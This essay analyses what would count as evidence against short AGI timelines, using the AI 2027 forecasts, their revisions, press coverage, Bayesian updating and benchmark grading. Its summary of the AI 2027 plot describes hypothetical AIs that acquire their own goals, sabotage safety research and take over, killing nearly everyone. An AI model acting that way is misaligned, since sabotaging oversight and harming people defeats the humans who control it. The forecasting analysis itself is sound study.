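# What would count as evidence against short AGI timelines

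## What did the short-timeline forecasts predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. A "timeline" is a forecaster's estimate of when AGI will arrive, and it counts as short if it gives a large probability to AGI within about five years. Such estimates have become common. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, reproduces a graph in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. Whether events count against a short timeline depends on exactly what the forecaster said, and many readers have misunderstood the best-known forecast.

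### The scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, makes that case through a dated scenario, a best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive and what would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at the research institute RAND, specialised in the numerical timelines. Thomas Larsen drafted much of the scenario with Kokotajlo and Lifland, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

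Lifland summarized the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026. Through the end of 2026, AI mostly just gets better, especially at coding. By early 2026, AI helps the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, make progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as humans alone would. In early 2027, the systems come close to fully automating coding, and China steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Then a feedback loop begins in which more capable AI does faster research, which produces more capable AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe a takeoff over the course of 2027 from full coding automation to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Alexander's summary at launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, gives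 slightly later dates, with AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

Meanwhile the AIs have acquired goals of their own, and staff notice signs that they are sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down, and the scenario has an ending for each outcome. If they race on, misaligned AIs build a robot economy in 2028 and kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. If they slow down, the company uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer design, which works. Lifland concedes that humanity gets lucky in the second ending.

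The dates rest on a two-step argument that coding automation could come by 2026 or early 2027 and that AGI could follow within months or a year. When the project began in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought that models mainly lacked the ability to stay on course through long tasks and catch their own mistakes, and that developers had barely begun to scale up training for it. Lifland adds that if coding automation arrives later, AGI will tend to take longer to follow, because the lengths of the two steps are correlated. Early automation would suggest that it took relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, so the step to AGI would probably be short as well.

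### Three milestones that all get called AGI

When the AXRP interviewer asked why to expect superhuman AI in 2027, Lifland first asked which milestone he meant. Lifland's group uses several, and three matter most for understanding its forecasts.

An Automated Coder (AC) exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the group means by AGI.

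Suppose that at the end of 2027 a company's engineers no longer write code and would be helpless without the AI that does. People still decide which experiments are worth running, because they do it better than the AI. No AI can match a first-rate surgeon's diagnosis or lawyer's judgment. The company has an AC but no SAR, and TED-AI does not exist. Someone who had predicted "AGI by 2027" could claim to have been right if they meant automated programming, but would have been wrong if they meant TED-AI.

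In April 2025 Lifland's median forecast for a "superhuman coder", the coding milestone the group then used, was 2030, a year before his median for AGI. The group has since replaced the superhuman coder with the AC, which it regards as a somewhat weaker milestone. Forecasts for the two are therefore not quite comparable, even though both are loosely about "automating coding".

### The likeliest year and the median

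A forecast is a spread of probability over many years, but people usually report it as a single date. The AI Futures Project uses two such dates, which it defines in its January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The modal year, or mode, is the year in which the milestone is most likely to arrive. The median is the time by which there is a 50% chance that it has arrived.

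In a symmetrical, single-peaked distribution the two coincide. Forecasts of difficult projects are usually lopsided, because a project can only run so far ahead of schedule and can run behind it almost without limit. Here is an invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in that year | 10% | 22% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 25% |
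| Chance of arrival by the end of it | 10% | 32% | 47% | 59% | 68% | 75% | |

The last 25% of the probability is spread thinly over many years, so year 2 is the mode. The median is in year 4, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully call year 2 the most likely year for AGI and still offer two-to-one odds that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year.

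The group's actual forecasts extend further after the median than before it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave percentiles, as of August 2026, for the arrival of an AC. Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on arrival by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030, so his median falls ten months after his 10% date and 29 months before his 90% date. Lifland's forecast is far more lopsided, with 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

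Writing a forecast as a story can make the predicted date even earlier. Suppose a project has three consecutive steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. A writer who chooses the most likely length for every step gets a total of three years. But the chance that all three steps take one year is only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the most likely total is five years, at 43%. Lifland described a related problem to AXRP. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, although the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. The team tried to correct for this, but Lifland suspects they didn't correct enough.

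In a note added to the front page of AI 2027 in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so Kokotajlo, the lead author, thought it more likely than not that 2027 would end without AGI. Alexander told readers at launch to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that things would go that fast or faster.

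### How the dates moved

The authors have revised their forecasts often, and the milestone they report has changed. The table gives medians except in its last row, and uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 (as of December 2024) |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | |
| April 2025 (publication) | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
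| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely during 2027 | likely during 2027 |

Dates in the same column can refer to different milestones. Kokotajlo's January 2026 entry, December 2030, is for AGI, while his April entry, mid-2028, is for an AC. For the same milestone, his forecast moved earlier by about a year and a half, rather than the two and a half years between those dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the shift mostly to faster progress than they had expected in agentic coding, meaning coding by AI that works on its own through many steps. Their medians for TED-AI moved by a similar amount.

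The November 2026 revision went further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a SAR in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The largest single reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, of how much AI now speeds up AI research at Anthropic. The group's probabilities that TED-AI, its definition of AGI, will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

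The lengthening of timelines in 2025 was small compared with the earlier shortening. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, roughly 2050 in early 2020, about 2030 by the end of 2020, and 2027 in December 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 by January 2024. Kokotajlo's early figures are rough, because Lifland inferred the first two from the chance Kokotajlo gave to human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and the late-2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which may not coincide with AGI. Some critics take these revisions as a sign that no outcome could refute the forecast. Whether they are right depends on how a missed date changes the probability of a forecast.

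### What the newspapers compared

The forecast delay that reached the general public came around New Year 2026. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Several newspapers took this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories.

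The AI Futures Project replied with a list of each outlet's errors. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident AGI would arrive in 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with a date from the new model, and the Washington Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. Kokotajlo's median AGI date moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. Measuring from the old mode of 2027 instead increases the apparent delay to about three and a half years.

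The model's website showed the date produced by setting each of the model's many uncertain inputs to its median value. That date can differ a good deal from the median of the full range of simulated outcomes. The displayed inputs were also Lifland's, but four papers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. An article that subtracted 2027 from that date was therefore comparing different statistics from two people, and it described the difference as one man's change of mind.

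The authors took part of the blame for not reporting their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first. They also wrote to the publications. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong, according to a comment under the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

### Was the title fair?

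All of this stems from putting a year in the title. A reader raised the issue again in response to Ord's essay, in which he argues that lasting disagreement between experts calls for a broad distribution over dates. The reader asked why people whose medians were 2028 and 2031 had not set their story in 2029 or 2030. Choosing the single likeliest year seemed a little disingenuous to this reader, who also worried that if 2027 passes quietly, much of the public will conclude that these people are always wrong and stop listening to a warning that may still be sound.

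Lifland answered that a modal year is a fair choice as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about using the mode. He said the year was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a blend. By the time that view had shifted to 2028, he explained, redoing the near-final draft would have taken a lot of work. Lifland allowed that it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's. Another participant argued against the objector that if a grave danger might arrive much sooner than people expect, it is prudent to warn them of the early date even when its probability is under 50%.

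Lifland's rule has two conditions, and the scenario meets the first better than the second. Alexander's "80th percentile fast" puts 2027 at about the 20th percentile of arrival dates, which is inside the band but near its edge. The objection is stronger on disclosure. At publication, the longer medians were in a footnote on the front page and in Alexander's separate launch post, and the front page did not plainly state that 2027 was a mode until more than seven months later. It is also doubtful that disclosure can do much to counter a title. An Irish Examiner story from the same January, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, told readers that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, but its headline still announced a delay.

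## Does a missed date refute a probability?

If 2027 ends without AGI, a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance by then can correctly reply that the forecast gave this outcome a 60% chance. Many people will still conclude that the short-timeline forecasters were wrong. Critics hear the reply as an excuse because a forecaster can give it after any number of misses.

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, ran into the same difficulty. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he conceded that no finite set of observations can contradict a probability. Even a hundred heads in a row don't logically rule out that a coin is fair, because a fair coin has a tiny chance of producing them. Physicists reject probability hypotheses anyway, and Popper's explanation was that they decide to treat extremely improbable results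 as ruled out. He called rejecting a hypothesis in this way "practical falsification". He thought some such decision was necessary, because without it one could attribute even the law of gravity to a long run of coincidences among randomly moving particles.

A single missed date falls far short of that standard, because an outcome with a 60% chance isn't improbable. Popper was also writing about repeatable experiments, and AGI can arrive for the first time only once. His rule forbids systematic deviations, such as those always in the same direction, so it has little bearing on one miss but is relevant to a forecaster who keeps missing on the same side.

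### What one miss is worth

A missed date can lower confidence in a forecast without refuting it, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. If model S forecasts short timelines and model L forecasts long ones, the odds of S against L after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the observation under S divided by its probability under L.

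In this illustrative example, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under S and a 3% chance under L, and a reader starts out thinking S and L are equally likely. A miss has a 60% chance under S and a 97% chance under L, so it would lower the reader's belief in S from 50% to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.97), or about 38%. A hit would raise it to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.03), or about 93%. The middle row of the table shows the results if the chance of arrival under S were 90%.

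| Chance of AGI by end of 2027 | Belief in the model after a miss | Belief after a hit | Brier score for a miss | Brier score for a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: 40% | 38% | 93% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| S, if it had been 90% | 9% | 97% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| L: 3% (against S at 40%) | 62% | 7% | 0.0009 | 0.94 |

A hit raises belief in S much more than a miss lowers it, but the reader thinks a hit is unlikely, at 21.5% (the average of 40% and 3%). Weighted by the chance of each result, the average belief in S after the test is still exactly 50%, so nobody can know in advance that the test will favour S.

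The size of the update also depends on the rival model's forecast. If L had given AGI a 20% chance instead of 3%, a miss would have moved the reader only from 50% to 43%, because a miss would have been fairly likely under both models. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that expected AI's takeoff to last much longer than in AI 2027, reported a similarly modest update when it called early results "light" evidence for its view.

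A miss would now count more against the real forecasts than it would have at first. Alexander gave a one in five chance at launch, and a miss at those odds would lower our reader's probability from 50% to 45%. With the same L, a miss would lower it to about 40% for the lowest of Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecasts for TED-AI (35%) and to 27% for the highest (65%).

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a programmer's sceptical reply to the scenario, Lunt (2025) argues that the forecasters are still predicting doomsday in about 2027, even though they offer a distribution. Lunt compares them to someone who claims to be highly uncertain about when they will die, but names an exact second on a Thursday in January 2073 and produces a curve that peaks sharply there.

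The table answers part of this, since a miss counts much more against a 90% forecast than a 40% one. Lunt's objection to where the numbers came from is stronger. To estimate how long the step from superhuman coder to SAR would take, the authors listed four possibilities and weighted them 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, and Lunt could find no basis for the weights except intuition. That is a reason to start with less than even odds on S, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. A reader who starts at 20% should end at about 13% after a miss.

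### Grading the forecaster

The Brier score in the table measures the forecaster's accuracy. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, where arrival counts as 1 and non-arrival as 0, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes 40% expects a score of 0.24 from saying 40%, 0.38 from saying 3%, and 0.49 from saying 90%.

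If AGI has not arrived by the predicted date, anyone who gave it a 0% chance gets the best possible score, including people who say 0% to everything. A single score is therefore a poor guide to skill. Judging skill requires an average over many questions, and a forecaster who predicts only the arrival of AGI supplies just one.

### What happens to the remaining years

A missed date also changes the forecast within each model. The invented forecast that illustrated the mode and the median gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within two years. If those years pass without AGI, dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.68 makes them add up to 100% again. Year 3 then rises from 15% to 22%, year 4 rises from 12% to 18%, and the median moves from early in year 4 to late in year 5.

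This forecaster has pushed the date back by about a year and a half after learning only that two years have passed without AGI. Keeping the original date would have been a mistake. The forecaster now puts AGI 2.8 years away, slightly closer than the earlier 3.3.

A reader weighing S against L has to both shift belief between the models and rescale each one. If S originally gave 15% to arrival during 2028 and L gave 2%, the reader's probability for 2028 was 8.5% before the deadline. After a miss it is about 11%, even though the reader now trusts S less, because some of the probability once assigned to earlier years has moved to 2028. The probability of AGI by the end of 2028 has dropped from 30% to the same 11%.

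### Why a miss in 2030 would count for more

One argument holds that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high now and should fall around the end of the decade. AI companies have increased the computing power used in training mainly by spending much more on it each year, and they can't keep multiplying their spending unless AI earns enough to pay for it. If AGI doesn't come first, the money for that growth could run out between 2027 and 2029, and the slowdown would show in new models about a year later. Progress would then rely more on cheaper chips and new ideas.

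Suppose S takes this into account. It gives 40% by the end of 2027, another 35% over the next three years, and the last 25% spread evenly over the following 25 years. L gives 3% and 7% for the same first two periods and leaves 90% for later. If AGI had not arrived by the start of 2028, anyone who still believed S would see a 58% chance of it within three years (35 ÷ 60). If it had not arrived by the start of 2031, that three-year chance would be 12% (3 ÷ 25). The reader who began at even odds between S and L would give S a 38% probability after the first miss and 22% after the second. So someone who believed S would still expect AGI soon after the first miss, but not after the second.

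The argument is weakest in assuming that compute determines the pace of progress. If AI is speeding up AI research, better algorithms could make up for slower growth in spending. AGI may also need a capability that more spending can't guarantee by a given date, such as continuing to learn on the job by changing its own weights. Researchers might work that out in 2028 or in 2040. If many companies are trying and none has succeeded by 2028, that would be some evidence that the problem is hard, but there is no date by which it has to be solved.

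### The charge of pushing the date back

The complaint about moving dates is about a habit of repeatedly postponing them. Bouchard (2025) addressed it to effective altruists, among whom short timelines are common, in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*. The post compares short-timeline forecasters to Elon Musk, who by Bouchard's count has announced about seven times since 2018 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within roughly a year. Bouchard wrote that AI 2027 "was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029", and the Metaculus forecast for AGI had slipped from 2030 to 2033 within 2025.

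Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, found the same habit in Musk's AI predictions in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he claimed that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered a million-dollar bet each time and got no answer.

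Bouchard accepts that moving a date is not wrong in itself, but asks when a reasonable adjustment becomes the same mistake repeated, and doubts that there is an easy answer. Arithmetic gives part of one. A forecaster can coherently assign the same chance of arrival to every year, as people do with radioactive decay, so that the median is always *m* years away. The chance of seeing nothing for *t* years is then 2 to the power −*t*/*m*. Seven empty years have a chance of 1 in 128 if the median is always one year away, and 38% if it is always five years away. Musk's record is therefore damning even on a generous reading, but seven years of saying "about five years away" would count only weakly against a forecaster.

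The AI 2027 team replies that its dates have moved both ways. The charge had some merit when Bouchard wrote, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been getting later for most of 2025. The risk expert Malcolm Murray told the Irish Examiner that many others had also lengthened their timelines because they were realising how uneven AI's abilities were. But in the history that the AI Futures Project compiled, Kokotajlo's median had earlier stayed at the same date for two years, and the group's revisions since January 2026 have all been towards earlier dates.

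The history includes reasons for many of the changes. Lifland shortened his timeline in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and lengthened it in mid-2025 partly because the team had corrected its model.

A pattern of revisions is most plainly faulty when the revisions are predictable. A forecaster who expects to give AGI by 2030 a lower probability next year should give it that lower probability today. Revisions that always go the same way suggest that the forecaster keeps failing to learn from them, which comes close to the systematic deviation that Popper's rule forbids.

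Forecasts that move in both directions can also be faulty if the swings are too large. For a coherent forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the squares of all the changes up to the final answer should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 40%, that is 0.24. If someone goes from 40% to 10%, up to 60% and back to 15%, the squared changes already total 0.54. This might happen once through bad luck, but a forecaster who does it regularly is overreacting to news. The test requires a series of probabilities for one fixed milestone and date, so medians alone aren't enough.

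Lifland and colleagues' record clears them of Musk's habit, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are reliable. They report that METR's estimate implied AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at under 4%. If the estimate is right, the model failed worse than S would by missing 2027, because it predicted too small a speed-up. The group looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

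### When the forecast has a condition

The November 2026 forecast of a SAR in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In the same post, its authors urge the whole industry to pause and then governments to reach an international agreement. If that happens, 2027 may pass without a SAR, but the miss won't test the forecast because its assumption won't have held.

To estimate what will happen, readers need to account for the chance of a slowdown. If the chance of a SAR is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance of a SAR is 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). Graders should score the 60% forecast only if there was no slowdown.

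Forecasters can use such a condition to excuse a miss. Bouchard predicted that some would claim AI had been on course all along and that safety measures had held it back. Forecasters can guard against this by defining in advance what counts as a slowdown. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, a forum post that proposes dated tests for timelines, includes one that could serve: by January 2028, at least one of the top three labs publicly delays a frontier model by six months or more for safety reasons. Such a delay would be easy to identify, though it wouldn't necessarily slow the other labs.

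A three-month pause would explain a delay of only about three months, so if there were still no SAR three years later, that would count against the forecast. A pause might also be weak evidence for S over L. Companies and governments are more likely to stop if AI looks close to taking over its own development, which would suggest that the short-timeline forecasters had been right about the pace.

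### Criteria fixed in advance

Forecasters can avoid many of these arguments by agreeing on the test before they know the result. The result also has to depend on who is right. One of the *Hinge‑Questions* tests doesn't meet this second requirement. Under that test, a three-quarters fall in the time taken by equally large training runs would be strong evidence that software alone is speeding up AI, but a commenter pointed out that companies could achieve the same fall by building bigger clusters of chips.

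Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, have a bet on ten tasks that runs to the end of 2027. Ordinary people could do some of the tasks, while others would take exceptional people. In September 2026, Marcus counted approximately zero as solved, but he is a party to the bet and sixteen months remained. The range of tasks makes the bet a better test of TED-AI than of a SAR, because a company could automate its research with an AI that fails several of the ten.

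Lunt made public predictions for the end of 2027 so that a later claim to have been right would count. They say that by then AI will not be meaningfully self-improving, will not outperform most AI researchers or coders, and will not let a studio make a 2025-quality game in a month, and that the market for AI companions will at least double. These predictions are useful because they can prove a sceptic wrong too, and METR's estimate already casts doubt on the one about self-improvement. Others, such as "nothing particularly scary happens", depend heavily on judgement. Lunt also gives no probabilities, so a reader can count the errors but can't tell how surprised Lunt should be by them.

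*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) is a more careful attempt. It grades eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the AI researcher and investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and states what would change several of the verdicts. Its author discloses substantial help from an AI in writing it. The scorecard rated the prediction that models would outpace college graduates "on track" in June 2026. That verdict changes to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, the best models still can't complete most entry-level knowledge work without a human cleaning up afterwards.

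The one prediction already marked "wrong" was that open-source AI would fade. Its status returns to "open" if, for example, export controls or computing costs push open models more than about 18 months behind the frontier for two generations running. A commenter objected that the prediction hadn't clearly failed, because the leading companies still had a real advantage. The author conceded that the margin wasn't huge.

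The AGI forecast itself is due to be graded by 1 January 2028, and it will be marked "wrong" if no system has demonstrably automated a "meaningful" fraction of AI research engineering. The author called "meaningful" the hardest term to define, asked readers for suggestions, and promised a definition before the deadline. AI may already have met a loose definition by late 2026, whereas a company could have an Automated Coder and still fall short of a strict one.

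## How has AI 2027 scored so far?

AI 2027 gives figures for 2025 and 2026, so grading could start well before the end of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's 2025 predictions with what had happened and estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July, preliminary figures raised that estimate to about 75%.

### How a prediction becomes a pace

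For each numerical prediction, the two graders estimated a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity changed as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means it changed half as fast.

When AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. AI 2027 projected that company valuations would reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. Counting to the middle of June, the scenario allowed about two and a half months for a rise that took six, so the valuation grew at about 0.42 times the projected pace (2.5 ÷ 6). Lifland's figure was 0.44. A few months after the grading, he judged valuations to be about on trend again, so a single multiplier can change a lot when investors reprice a company.

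OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion that AI 2027 predicted. Revenue and valuation averaged about 80% of the predicted pace.

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The mean of all 15 multipliers is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo are mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, so they thought these figures gave compute too much weight. They averaged within each category first and then across categories, which lowered their own scenario's score to between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. This seems the better method because the seven compute measures largely track the same build-out.

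AI's uplift to software research, meaning how much faster the work goes with AI than without it, scored only 17%, mostly because the starting estimate was too high. For example, if forecasters expect uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.6 by the end of the year, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.35, it has grown by the expected 0.3. Measured from their starting estimate of 1.3, though, it has made only a sixth of the predicted increase. Kokotajlo has said that something like this happened, with the predicted growth rate about right but the predicted levels too high.

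The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, one of which had failed badly, and the late-2025 compute predictions, so some of the rise from 65% may come from grading different predictions.

The scenario's descriptions of events are harder to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the 2025 descriptions accurate, including personal-assistant agents that few people used and coding agents that were changing programmers' work, but they admitted that some were already true at publication. The scenario also put its leading company three to nine months ahead, whereas the real leaders were within about two months of each other. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. It describes China's government consolidating the country's AI projects, but the August graders saw no sign of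 this.

### From a pace to a date

The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to mid-2029.

This assumes a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. They first set their forecasting model to reproduce the late-2027 to mid-2029 takeoff without this slowdown, then added the slowdown. The takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, which would make the takeoff end earlier.

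The result is sensitive to the grade. According to the August update, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at a pace of 60%. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight and moved his forecast forward by one month because of it.

Much the same evidence can sound better or worse depending on whether the grader reports a delay in months or a pace of progress. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from autumn 2025, estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario, because the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But that means five months of predicted progress took six, a pace of 83%, and at that rate the delay would reach four months by January 2027. The post's estimate was also generous, because one of the mid-2025 predictions had still not come true at the end of the year.

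### A missed score on a faulty test

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The test consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, a model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The best score reached 74.5%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and was still only 81% in December.

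Two months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a solution that used any other name would fail. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the text or the solution of some problems, which the models must have seen in training. The research group Epoch AI had once estimated that 5–10% of the test's problems contained errors, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the whole test "Flawed".

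These faults explain only part of the miss. In the audit, 82 problems were faulty, or about 16% of the test. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so it could hardly reach 85% without luck or some memory of the answers. But the actual score of 74.5% was well below 84%, and only 2.5 points above the starting score. Progress on the test was slow in mid-2025, but it is much less certain that programming ability was improving equally slowly, because a disproportionate share of the problems still unsolved were faulty.

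### GPT-5 and the four-hour curve

Another apparent failure came in August 2025, when METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's new GPT-5. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, compared with 20 minutes at 80% for the best earlier models. A curve on a graph published with AI 2027 rose faster than exponentially and passed four hours at 80% by the end of 2025.

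In *tdko's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdko called the 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model released that year would do eight times better. One of the scenario's authors agreed that things were going more slowly than in AI 2027. He apologised for the graph, which showed a simplified version of the team's model, and accepted that readers could fairly judge the team by it. But he argued that GPT-5 was not strong evidence against the full model's central path, which led to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

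By the February 2026 grading, the 80% time horizon was growing 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph and 1.04 times as fast as on that central path, so tdko was right about the graph. Some commenters had gone further and predicted that growth would level off. One of them thought this was happening after Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below GPT-5 in autumn 2025. But early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours at 50% success, five times GPT-5's figure.

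### A curve that always reaches infinity

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* bases its dates partly on extending METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It gives about 40% probability to each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. A single model's score could hardly have settled whether the curve has that shape.

The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the consequences. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. These times form a geometric series, and even an infinite number of them add up to only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. In symbols, with *t* in months and a starting horizon of *H*₀,

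*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2ⁿ, where *n* = ln(1 − 0.1*t*/4.5) ÷ ln 0.9

As *t* approaches 45, *n* grows without limit. The starting horizon only multiplies the result, so it doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon in the team's program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

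titotal concluded that the form of the curve was doing much of the work that data should have done. The 10% was especially troubling, because the original model allowed no uncertainty in it and the team had not explained why it chose that number.

The formula also shows why METR's GPT-5 measurement could not distinguish a trend with a constant doubling time from an accelerating one. A trend that starts at 15 minutes and doubles every 4.5 months reaches 32 minutes after five months, and the accelerating trend reaches 33. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 8 to 65 minutes. After three years, the two trends would be at 64 hours and about 10,000 hours.

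Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, acknowledged several mistakes, withdrew one argument for acceleration and awarded titotal $500. He defended the general shape of the trend, arguing that each increase in task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one day to ten. He wrote that anyone confident the trend has no such built-in acceleration should consider superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, but should still give them more than a 10% chance if they accept the rest of the model. He also argued that forecasters have to estimate some things without data, and that their model was the least bad one available. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model's graphs should match past data, and finds titotal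 too strict in places.

Lifland is right that no forecast of AGI can rest on data alone. But if the answer depends mainly on a number that nobody has measured, the model largely records the forecasters' judgement. The team's later model had the same sensitivity. When a reader removed the acceleration, the date for an Automated Coder moved to 2042. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project listed disagreement about acceleration among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons, and added two other methods. All three gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the same people chose the inputs and conceded that their existing views might have influenced their choices.

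### What the grade leaves untested

The grade can't settle the argument with titotal, because the scenario's date did not come from the published model. Kokotajlo has explained that he first chose 2027 based on broader arguments and a cruder early model, and that the team mostly used the later modelling to check whether the story was plausible. Events could match the scenario even if the model was wrong, as they would have for the first five months under either curve. A sound model could also get a poor grade because of a faulty test or a bad starting estimate, as with uplift.

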